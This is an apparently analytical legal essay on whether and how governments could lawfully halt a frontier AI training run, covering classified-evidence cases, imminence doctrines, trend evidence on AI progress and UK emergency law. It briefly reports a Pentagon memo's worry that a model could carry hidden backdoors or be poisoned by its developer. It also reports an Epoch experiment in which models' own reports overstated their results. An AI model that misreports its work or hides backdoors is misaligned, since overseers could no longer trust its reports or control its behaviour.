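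The government may not have to compensate a company that it only orders to stop work. In 1942 it closed most American gold mines, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing metals the war effort needed. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. Courts generally judge such restrictions by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. An AI developer would have a weak claim to compensation if the halt were short and it could use its chips for other work, and a stronger one if the halt lasted for years and made the hardware obsolete.

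A judge won't normally block a lawful seizure just because the government hasn't paid yet, as long as the company can sue for payment later.

### The developer's chances

If the president halted the training run in the test case under inherent power or the Defense Production Act, the developer would probably win by arguing that the president lacked the authority to do so. An export control letter barring foreign staff from accessing the model weights would be much harder to defeat. The developer's best additional argument against either order would be the lack of a prior hearing. Its free speech claim would be weak unless officials had punished it for criticism or banned publication.

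Suppose instead that Congress had clearly authorized an agency to halt dangerous AI research, subject to ordinary review. The company's charts would easily support a finding that research had sped up, but the agency would still have to explain why that was dangerous. Lin faulted the Pentagon for a similar failure when it inferred sabotage from a company's stubbornness without explaining the connection. Tests showing that each new version of the AI was better at breaking into computer systems, or harder to supervise, would help the agency explain the danger.

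A judge could suspend an order within days. In 1952 a trial judge blocked Truman's steel seizure after three weeks, and the Supreme Court issued its final ruling 55 days after his order. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule, and the company asked for a rehearing in October. At the test case's pace of one round of improvements every two months, 200 days allows three rounds. The developer would lose all three if the judge refused a temporary block, but with a block in place the model could advance three generations before an appeals court ruled.

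## Acting against technology firms on classified evidence

Courts reviewing a government decision ordinarily assume that both sides can read the file behind it. When a government acts for national security, part of the file is often classified, so only people with a security clearance may read it. A company can't correct mistakes in evidence it hasn't seen. American courts developed many of the rules for such cases in disputes involving Chinese and Russian technology firms. In 2026 the Pentagon used two statutes on supply chain sabotage against Anthropic, an American company.

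### How a government withholds evidence

The simplest method is to leave the secret material out of the case. The government must then win on public evidence, and the company can contest everything the judge relies on. The government can also claim the state secrets privilege to withhold secret material from a company that needs it for its own case. A judge may dismiss the lawsuit if nobody can argue it fairly without the secrets.

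Officials can instead show the evidence to the judge alone. Congress has expressly allowed this for sanctions under IEEPA and, since 2024, for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The company can still argue that the statute doesn't permit the measure or that the public reasons are inadequate, but it can only guess at the classified evidence. If officials have misunderstood the technology, no one present when the judge reviews that evidence can point out the mistake.

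A third option is to give the company a summary of the evidence, or a copy with passages blacked out. If a summary alleges that one of the company's engineers met a foreign intelligence officer in Vienna in March, the company can produce the engineer's travel records. If it alleges only "links to a foreign government", the company can do little more than deny them. In some cases, including those of Guantanamo detainees, American judges have let lawyers with security clearance read secret material on condition that they don't discuss it with their clients.

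### The right to see the unclassified evidence

In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies planning wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Such orders were rare. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, counts five blocked deals between 1975 and 2018.

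In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a constitutional right to be notified, to see the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and to rebut it, even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's findings. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and it did not decide whether Ralls's wind farms were dangerous.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia applied the same rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had relisted Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, without first showing it the unclassified evidence. Garcia held that once officials had tentatively decided to list a company, they had to disclose that evidence and let the company reply, at least in writing, before the decision became final. They could postpone this only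 by showing a specific need. The Pentagon argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to China, but it never explained how that applied to a publicly traded company already on the list.

This right offers limited protection because a company can win on it and still face the restriction. The judges left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. An AI developer that won on the same ground might get to read the evidence while its training run stayed halted.

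### How thin the evidence can be

The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company in January 2021. It relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received for helping to build Chinese socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing in March. He noted that hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the award, including makers of infant formula, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. In May he suspended the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, for similar reasons. Courts still reject listings based on weak evidence. In August 2026 another judge suspended the listing of the drug research company WuXi AppTec after finding factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

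In its report on the drone maker DJI, the Pentagon kept one of its reasons secret by blacking out all but the heading of a section on how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge received a complete copy but did not rely on it, and instead upheld the finding using the arguments of the Pentagon's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) rejected this approach because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and the secret passage might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers chose. The trial judge can now read the passage and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

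DJI lost on its other arguments, including one about evidence. The Pentagon had found that DJI was receiving Chinese state aid, relying largely on a news article about the benefits available to companies with a certain official status. DJI objected that eligibility for benefits didn't prove it had received any. Garcia thought the inference reasonable, which was all the substantial evidence standard required.

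### When Congress acts against a company

Companies have had less success challenging decisions made by Congress. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and Congress banned the software from government systems that December. Kaspersky argued that Congress was punishing it without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 2018, holding that Congress could reasonably protect government computers from the risk that Russia would exploit the software, with or without the company's help.

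In 2020 a Texas judge rejected a challenge by the Chinese company Huawei to a statute that restricted federal agencies' purchases of its equipment. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld a Federal Communications Commission rule against spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from companies the commission considers security risks. The judges thought the commission had the expertise to assess such risks.

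In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government gave the Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, but the Court stated that it had relied only on the public record. That record showed how much data TikTok collected on some 170 million American users and how Chinese law could force its owner to hand data over. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had ignored the classified filings, because such evidence raised serious constitutional concerns.

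None of these cases required the government to prove that the company had already done harm. That might encourage an official who has only trend evidence, but the statutes addressed a foreign state's potential leverage over a company, which the government could largely show from public sources. They restricted sales or ownership, not research. Legislation is also slow. Congress passed the TikTok statute nearly four years after President Trump first tried to ban the app.

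### Anthropic as a supply chain risk

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government later conceded that no statute allowed it to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their military work. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

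| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The military's national security systems | Agencies' information technology more widely |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Officials must consult procurement staff and explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | The company must get notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
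| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote the four-page memorandum behind the first designation. He warned that Claude would be a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and might contain hidden backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic criticised the Pentagon in the press. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, a post Michael did not hold. He was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

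By the time Judge Lin ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tested each version before using it and offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering.

The statute let the Pentagon limit what it disclosed, but the government filed the whole record on the court's public docket. Anthropic still did not see the reasons before the designation. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it sued. If the Pentagon had classified Michael's memorandum and shown it only to the judge, the memorandum's mistake about remote access might have gone uncorrected.

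The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could give Anthropic its reasons after acting against it. Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, other judges on the court had required disclosure before a designation unless the government showed a specific need for delay. The rulings are compatible if the Pentagon had to act at once. That is easier to argue about software already used in military operations than about adding a company to a list. But officials planned to take up to six months to phase out Claude, which makes the claim of urgency less convincing.

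*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon by arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of vital AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the company a potential saboteur.

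Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction even for a week, but the injunction doesn't affect the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. In its October petition for rehearing, Anthropic told the full court that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion stands unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes.

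### Closed hearings in Britain

A British court can hold a closed hearing without the company or its own lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues for the company. Parliament created this system for immigration cases in 1997 and extended it to civil claims generally in 2013.

A special advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses, point out gaps in the evidence and argue that ministers should disclose more. None of that happens when an American judge reads a secret file alone. But after seeing the secret material, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the company. In a case about AI research, the advocate might see a chart of completed experiments but be unable to ask its engineers what counted as an experiment.

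How much the excluded side must be told depends on what it stands to lose. In a 2009 case about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. Two years later, in *Home Office v Tariq*, the Supreme Court held that this minimum did not apply to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A company that stands to lose only money therefore can't be sure of getting even a summary of the evidence.

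The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in 2013, in the sanctions case *Bank Mellat*, after the government insisted that the justices read a secret judgment from a lower court. The justices later concluded that the secret judgment had made no difference to the appeal.

### Reasons that a court can test: *Kadi II*

The EU's Court of Justice requires more of the authorities. *Commission v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*, concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen in 2001 because the United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court held that at least one reason for such a measure must be specific enough to test, supported by evidence, and sufficient by itself to justify the measure.

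If the authorities want to keep evidence secret, EU judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, the judges ignore the evidence. If it is, they look for a compromise, such as giving the affected person a summary, and consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because that person could not answer it. In Kadi's case, the authorities had little more than a short UN summary. The Court found one allegation too vague and the others unsupported, so the freeze on his assets was unlawful.

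Under this approach, the authorities can keep evidence secret, but they may have to accept a weaker case. That gives them a reason to disclose whatever they safely can. American officials who can show everything to a judge alone don't have that reason. Strict review can still be slow, as in Kadi's case, where the Court ruled almost 12 years after the EU froze his money.

### When the developer knows more than the state

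Secrecy is easiest to defend when disclosure would destroy the source. If the government has intercepted messages about a plan to steal a model's weights, revealing them would lead the thieves to change how they communicate. Some evidence about AI is also dangerous in itself, such as working attack instructions produced by a model. If officials publish the questions in a classified safety test, developers can train their next models to pass it.

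Secrecy, however, hides mistakes and bad motives as well as sources. Amazon, which supplied the evidence behind the June export order, had a commercial stake in Anthropic. An informant with such a stake deserves some scrutiny, but the company subject to the order can scrutinize it only if it knows who the informant is. Other developers also cannot learn what to avoid if the government keeps its reasons secret.

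Evans suggests that courts should defer more when the government is trying to stop an adversary from getting stronger, since officials may well have secret information. Under this approach, courts should defer less when the government is trying to fix a weakness at home, because the evidence is more likely to be public and the security claim is more likely to hide an economic motive. An order to protect model weights from foreign spies would fall in the first group. An order to stop an American company's research because it is moving too fast looks more like ordinary regulation, even if officials describe it as national security.

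The test case also reverses the usual imbalance of knowledge. In the cases about Chinese companies, the government might have known things about Beijing's plans that the companies did not. Here the decisive evidence is the developer's own research records, which are secret for commercial reasons. Showing the developer those records would reveal only that the government has them. The main secret worth protecting would be the name of any employee who leaked them, and a summary could leave that out.

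The company would also want the evidence kept secret, because rivals could learn from its records which methods worked. It would ask the judge to seal the records, as American courts often do with trade secrets, and the public might then see neither side's evidence. A judge could reduce this problem by sealing only the methods and publishing the general findings, such as how much faster the research had become.

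A bigger danger for the government is that the developer will offer an explanation of the records that officials can't check. Lin accepted Anthropic's account of its technology partly because the Pentagon offered nothing to contradict it. The developer in the test case could likewise swear that its apparent speed-up came from counting smaller experiments. Without its own experts and access to the underlying data, the government could do little to rebut that claim, and classifying its file would not help. It could get the data by demanding the records under the Defense Production Act before ordering the developer to stop.

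If the official also had secret intelligence about a planned theft, the company might already employ people cleared to read it. The Pentagon, for example, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A judge could let cleared engineers at such a company examine the evidence alongside cleared lawyers. The engineers would understand the technical details better than a special advocate, but they would have to keep the evidence secret from most of their colleagues. The arrangement would fail if the government suspected one of those engineers of planning the theft.

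## Imminence: legal tests and warnings drawn from trends

Even if the developer and the government agree that research is speeding up, they may disagree about whether any danger is imminent. Lawyers apply that word to street protests, unsafe trenches, pesticides and buried waste, and its meaning ranges from "within minutes" to "within a year or two". It also appears in AI bills proposed in 2026 and in rules on reporting dangerous incidents within 24 hours. Some legal tests require the harm itself to be near, while others require only that the threat exist now, even if nobody gets hurt until much later. The choice between them could decide the test case, because trend evidence usually concerns harm that is some way off.

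### Harm that is about to happen

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed. The Court reversed the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader found guilty of advocating violence after he told a 1964 rally that the Klan might have to take revenge on the government. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because that was too indefinite to count as imminent.

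A court would apply *Brandenburg* to an AI developer only if the government tried to punish advocacy, and a training run isn't advocacy. But the case is at the strict end of the range of imminence tests, because judges are especially wary of letting officials silence critics based on a prediction.

International law has an equally strict test for when a country may strike first in self-defence. In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later told Britain that it would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An official who has had time to study a company's charts and draft an order could not meet that test.

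Governments have since loosened the imminence test. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states assessing imminence consider how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. The British government endorsed his approach in 2017. By analogy, the last good chance to stop a dangerous model might come before anyone copies its weights, long before the model hurts anybody. But a government can nearly always describe the present as its last chance. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that turned out not to exist, showed how badly such a judgement can go wrong.

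### Harm that would arrive before the ordinary procedure ends

The federal workplace safety statute defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm "immediately", or before officials could remove it through ordinary enforcement. The mining statute in the Utah scoops case has a similar definition, but it covers harm that could reasonably be expected before the hazard can be fixed. OSHA's inspectors have to ask a federal judge to close a workplace, and an order issued without notice to the employer can last at most five days.

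Read literally, the workplace definition could cover a danger several months away if enforcement took that long. OSHA reads it more narrowly in its guidance to workers, which describes harm that could occur within a short time, for example before the agency could investigate. For toxic substances, however, the guidance requires only that the dangerous exposure be near, even though the illness may come later.

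Pesticide law relies much more on the comparison with ordinary procedure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can permanently remove a pesticide from the market by cancelling its registration, but the hearings can take years. In the meantime, the agency can suspend the product if there is an "imminent hazard", which the statute defines mainly as a situation where continued use during the cancellation process would likely cause unreasonable harm.

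In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), a case about the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, the D.C. Circuit warned against limiting "imminent hazard" to "a concept of crisis". It required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the "year or two" that the administrative process would realistically take. The EPA suspended both products in 1974, partly because they had caused tumours in laboratory mice. The court upheld the suspension the next year, although any human cancers might have taken decades to appear.

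The EPA can also suspend a pesticide immediately, without the quick hearing that normally comes first. It suspended the weedkiller 2,4,5-T this way in 1979, after a study linked spraying in Oregon to miscarriages. Other scientists soon disputed the study. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge considered the harm expected during the few months that a suspension hearing would take. He would not have issued the order on that evidence, but he let it stand because he found the EPA's decision rational.

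So under pesticide law, the slower the ordinary procedure, the more dangers count as imminent. This makes sense, since the procedure can't prevent harm that occurs before it ends, but it also means an agency gains emergency power by working slowly.

The rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI at present because no ordinary federal procedure exists for halting a training run. The official might instead measure imminence against the time Congress needs to pass a law, but then almost any danger expected within several years would count as imminent. Congress would have to create the ordinary procedure along with the emergency power. It might also copy another part of pesticide law, under which "unreasonable" harm depends partly on a product's economic and social benefits.

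### Threats that exist now

Federal waste law has the loosest of these tests. Under a 1976 statute, the EPA can act when someone's handling of waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Citizens can sue under the same test. An endangerment is a risk, so the test can be met before any harm occurs, and the word "may" lowers the required certainty further.

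The Supreme Court interpreted this wording in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). A company had found petroleum waste under its property in Los Angeles, cleaned it up, and then sued the former owners for the cost. It lost because the waste was already gone when it sued. The justices required a threat "which is present now", though its effects may come later. A federal appeals court applied that reasoning in 2006 to mercury that a chemical plant had released into Maine's Penobscot River. The mercury was still there, and the court found a reasonable prospect of serious future harm enough to make a former owner of the plant pay for a study.

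The official in the test case would compare the developer's research to a leaking drum, because the research is happening now and is producing something that could eventually hurt people. The developer could reply that a drum already contains poison, while its current model has shown no dangerous ability and the model that might show one doesn't exist yet. The developer has the better argument if the speed-up is the only evidence. If tests showed that the current model could already break into power company networks, the threat would exist now, and the official would not have to predict when it would arrive.

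### How much precaution the courts allow

Even if the law accepts a distant harm, officials must justify their prediction. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed this if the fumes "will endanger" public health, but no study had shown that lead from cars had made particular people ill. The EPA relied on several kinds of imperfect evidence, including measurements of lead in the air and in people's blood.

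The D.C. Circuit upheld the order 5–4 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that people can be endangered before they are harmed, so the EPA didn't need proof of harm. Officials could draw conclusions from "trends among facts" and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", provided they explained their reasoning and didn't merely guess. They could also treat a small risk of a great harm as seriously as a large risk of a small one. Congress endorsed this approach when it amended the Act the following year.

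*Ethyl* is probably the best American precedent for acting on trend evidence, and its reasoning resembles the precautionary principle in European law. But the EPA had gone through a long public process and gave refiners years to comply. The case is therefore better support for a gradual rule on AI development than for an overnight halt.

The Supreme Court restricted precautionary regulation in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA assumed that no dose was safe and cut the workplace exposure limit from ten parts per million to one, without properly estimating the risk at ten. Five justices voted to strike down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly insignificant,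 but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. OSHA had to estimate the risk, though it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA then made the estimate and in 1987 adopted the same limit of one part per million. Requiring the estimate improved the evidence but left workers under the higher limit for seven more years. At the pace of the test case, the developer would complete more than 40 rounds of improvements in that time.

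### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published some of the most striking trend evidence of late 2026. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using the measure in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

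GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

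METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

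An official could use this record to show that OpenAI's pretraining had sped up sharply. The record comes from the developer, which had a commercial reason to keep it secret. The size of the change is less certain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The test data was also limited, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that concern in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He doubts it but doesn't rule it out.

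The record can't show why loss fell. AI might be doing more of the research. But in *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it may soon flatten. The developer in the test case could offer a similar explanation.

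Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall faster but two such indexes showed no matching change. METR's researchers suggest that the indexes also reflect how well a model uses a long answer to work through a problem, which can improve separately from loss.

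Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A limit on loss alone would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3 and would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

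The biggest gap in the evidence for a finding of imminent danger is the lack of an established link between a model's loss and harm. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked when OpenAI released the record. Under the Benzene case, an agency would have to connect a particular level of loss to a significant risk, and no published evidence establishes that connection.

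### Forecasts and a failed experiment

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even those who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

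The forecast uses several methods, and most of the results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the biggest influence on the forecast was a single METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it.

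The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company got one similar boost at a different time, and nobody credited the first boost to AI doing research. Epoch AI's undated analysis *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support. Around the time reasoning models appeared, progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allowed few attempts and no outside tools.

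A court can treat the forecast as evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously and expect it soon, though not as proof of the facts it relies on. *Ethyl* lets officials make projections from imperfect data, but a forecast that depends heavily on one uncertain estimate should carry little more weight than that estimate.

An October experiment by the research group Epoch AI provides contrary evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

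A developer could cite this as direct evidence that AI can't yet do the most creative part of AI research. But AI may still affect the pace, since a model can save researchers a great deal of time by writing code and running tests. The experiment also covers only one task and only released models, while the model in the test case is unreleased. The models' reports overstated their results, so an official should check whether the developer's records of faster progress come from people or from models describing their own work.

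### A hypothetical: three doublings

Analysts often measure AI progress by doubling time. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and later put the figure for newer models at about three and a half months (*METR Time Horizons*). In April 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives their reasons.

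Suppose experts agree that a model will become dangerous at a certain time horizon, that the developer's model is three doublings below it, and that each doubling takes 4 months. The model would become dangerous in 12 months. Suppose too that Congress has created an ordinary procedure for restricting AI development that takes 18 months. The danger would arrive six months before the procedure ended, so the official could meet the pesticide test. But the official could not meet *Brandenburg*'s test, because nothing harmful is about to happen.

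If the doubling time is between 4 and 8 months, the danger level arrives in 12 to 24 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that the danger will arrive before the procedure ends is exactly 50 per cent. That falls just short of "more likely than not", but might still be a "substantial likelihood". In pesticide cases, the manufacturer has the burden of proving that its product is safe, so evenly balanced evidence favours suspension. Congress would have to decide whether to put the same burden on AI developers.

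The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The time horizons were much less stable. One plausible error in the human timings could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. The table adds that error to the hypothetical.

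| Doubling time | Arrival of the danger level | Arrival if the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 7 to 17 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 11 to 25 months |
| 8 months | 24 months | 14 to 34 months |

If the doubling time is 4 months, the danger arrives before the 18-month procedure ends, even in the case most favourable to the developer. If the doubling time is 8 months, the danger probably arrives after it ends, but an error in the starting measurement could reverse that.

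Even these ranges assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company could therefore argue that its model's recent doublings were easier than the next ones will be.

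The official could wait to see how long the next doubling takes. That would narrow the range considerably, but if the faster estimate is right, it would use up a third of the time left. It would be better to begin the 18-month procedure at once and keep measuring. If the doubling time is 8 months, the procedure will finish about 6 months before the danger arrives. If it turns out to be 4 months, the official will have much stronger evidence for an emergency order.

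### Gravity discounted by improbability

Officials could also set timing aside and consider how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of 11 Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, though nobody thought a revolution was close. Chief Justice Vinson used a formula from appeals court judge Learned Hand, in which judges ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction. Vinson thought the government need not wait until the plotters had made their plans and were awaiting the signal.

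*Brandenburg* effectively replaced this approach in speech cases, largely because the older approach had let the government imprison people for a remote danger. Reasoning similar to the older approach survives in environmental law, including in *Ethyl*'s treatment of small risks of great harm. It also underlies comparing the harm from a false alarm with the harm from acting too late.

Suppose that a mistaken three-month halt would cost $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the halt would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile on average once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 1 per cent. An official who puts the probability at 2 per cent expects a loss of $20 billion from doing nothing and would order the halt, while a company expert who puts it at 0.5 per cent expects a loss of $5 billion and would not. If the halt had only an even chance of working,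 the threshold would rise to almost 2 per cent, and the official's estimate would barely justify the order.

The outcome depends on whether the probability is 0.5 or 2 per cent, and nobody can check which is right. Telling the two apart from a forecaster's record would take hundreds of comparable cases, and there are none. Even skilled forecasters can be far off when the trend changes. The AI Futures Project now believes an AI-driven speed-up is happening, but less than three months before its November update, its most aggressive model implied a probability of less than 4 per cent for that speed-up.

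The formula also treats a 2 per cent risk over the next month like a 2 per cent risk over the next decade, although a government with ten years can learn more and try milder measures first. Doubling times and the length of a procedure are uncertain too, but a company can dispute them with data. A court could reasonably use the gravity of the harm to decide whether the government may act, and the timing of the harm to decide how drastic the action may be. In the test case, the official could then demand monthly measurements now, but order a halt only if the danger would arrive before slower measures could stop it.

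## United Kingdom: the definition of an emergency and the proportionality test

A British minister who wanted to act on the developer's records would have a wider emergency power than any American federal official. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make temporary law on almost any subject once it is satisfied that an emergency exists. Parliament passed the Act after fuel protests, floods and foot-and-mouth disease in 2000 and 2001 exposed gaps in older legislation. However, the power has short time limits, and judges can examine whether a measure is proportionate as well as whether the law authorises it.

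### What counts as an emergency

An emergency under the Act is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its regions. War or terrorism also counts if it threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Act counts only the following as damage to human welfare: death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. An event qualifies if it "may cause" one of these.

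An AI system that attacked hospital or bank networks would easily fit this definition. A foreign government's theft of a model's weights probably wouldn't fit by itself, because the definition covers threats to national security only from war or terrorism. The definition also doesn't list mass unemployment.

The event can happen abroad, so a minister could treat a training run in Texas as an emergency for the UK. But the regulations must name the parts of the UK where they apply, and they wouldn't stop the machines in Texas. They could stop people in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, from working on the run.

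### Necessity, urgency and existing law

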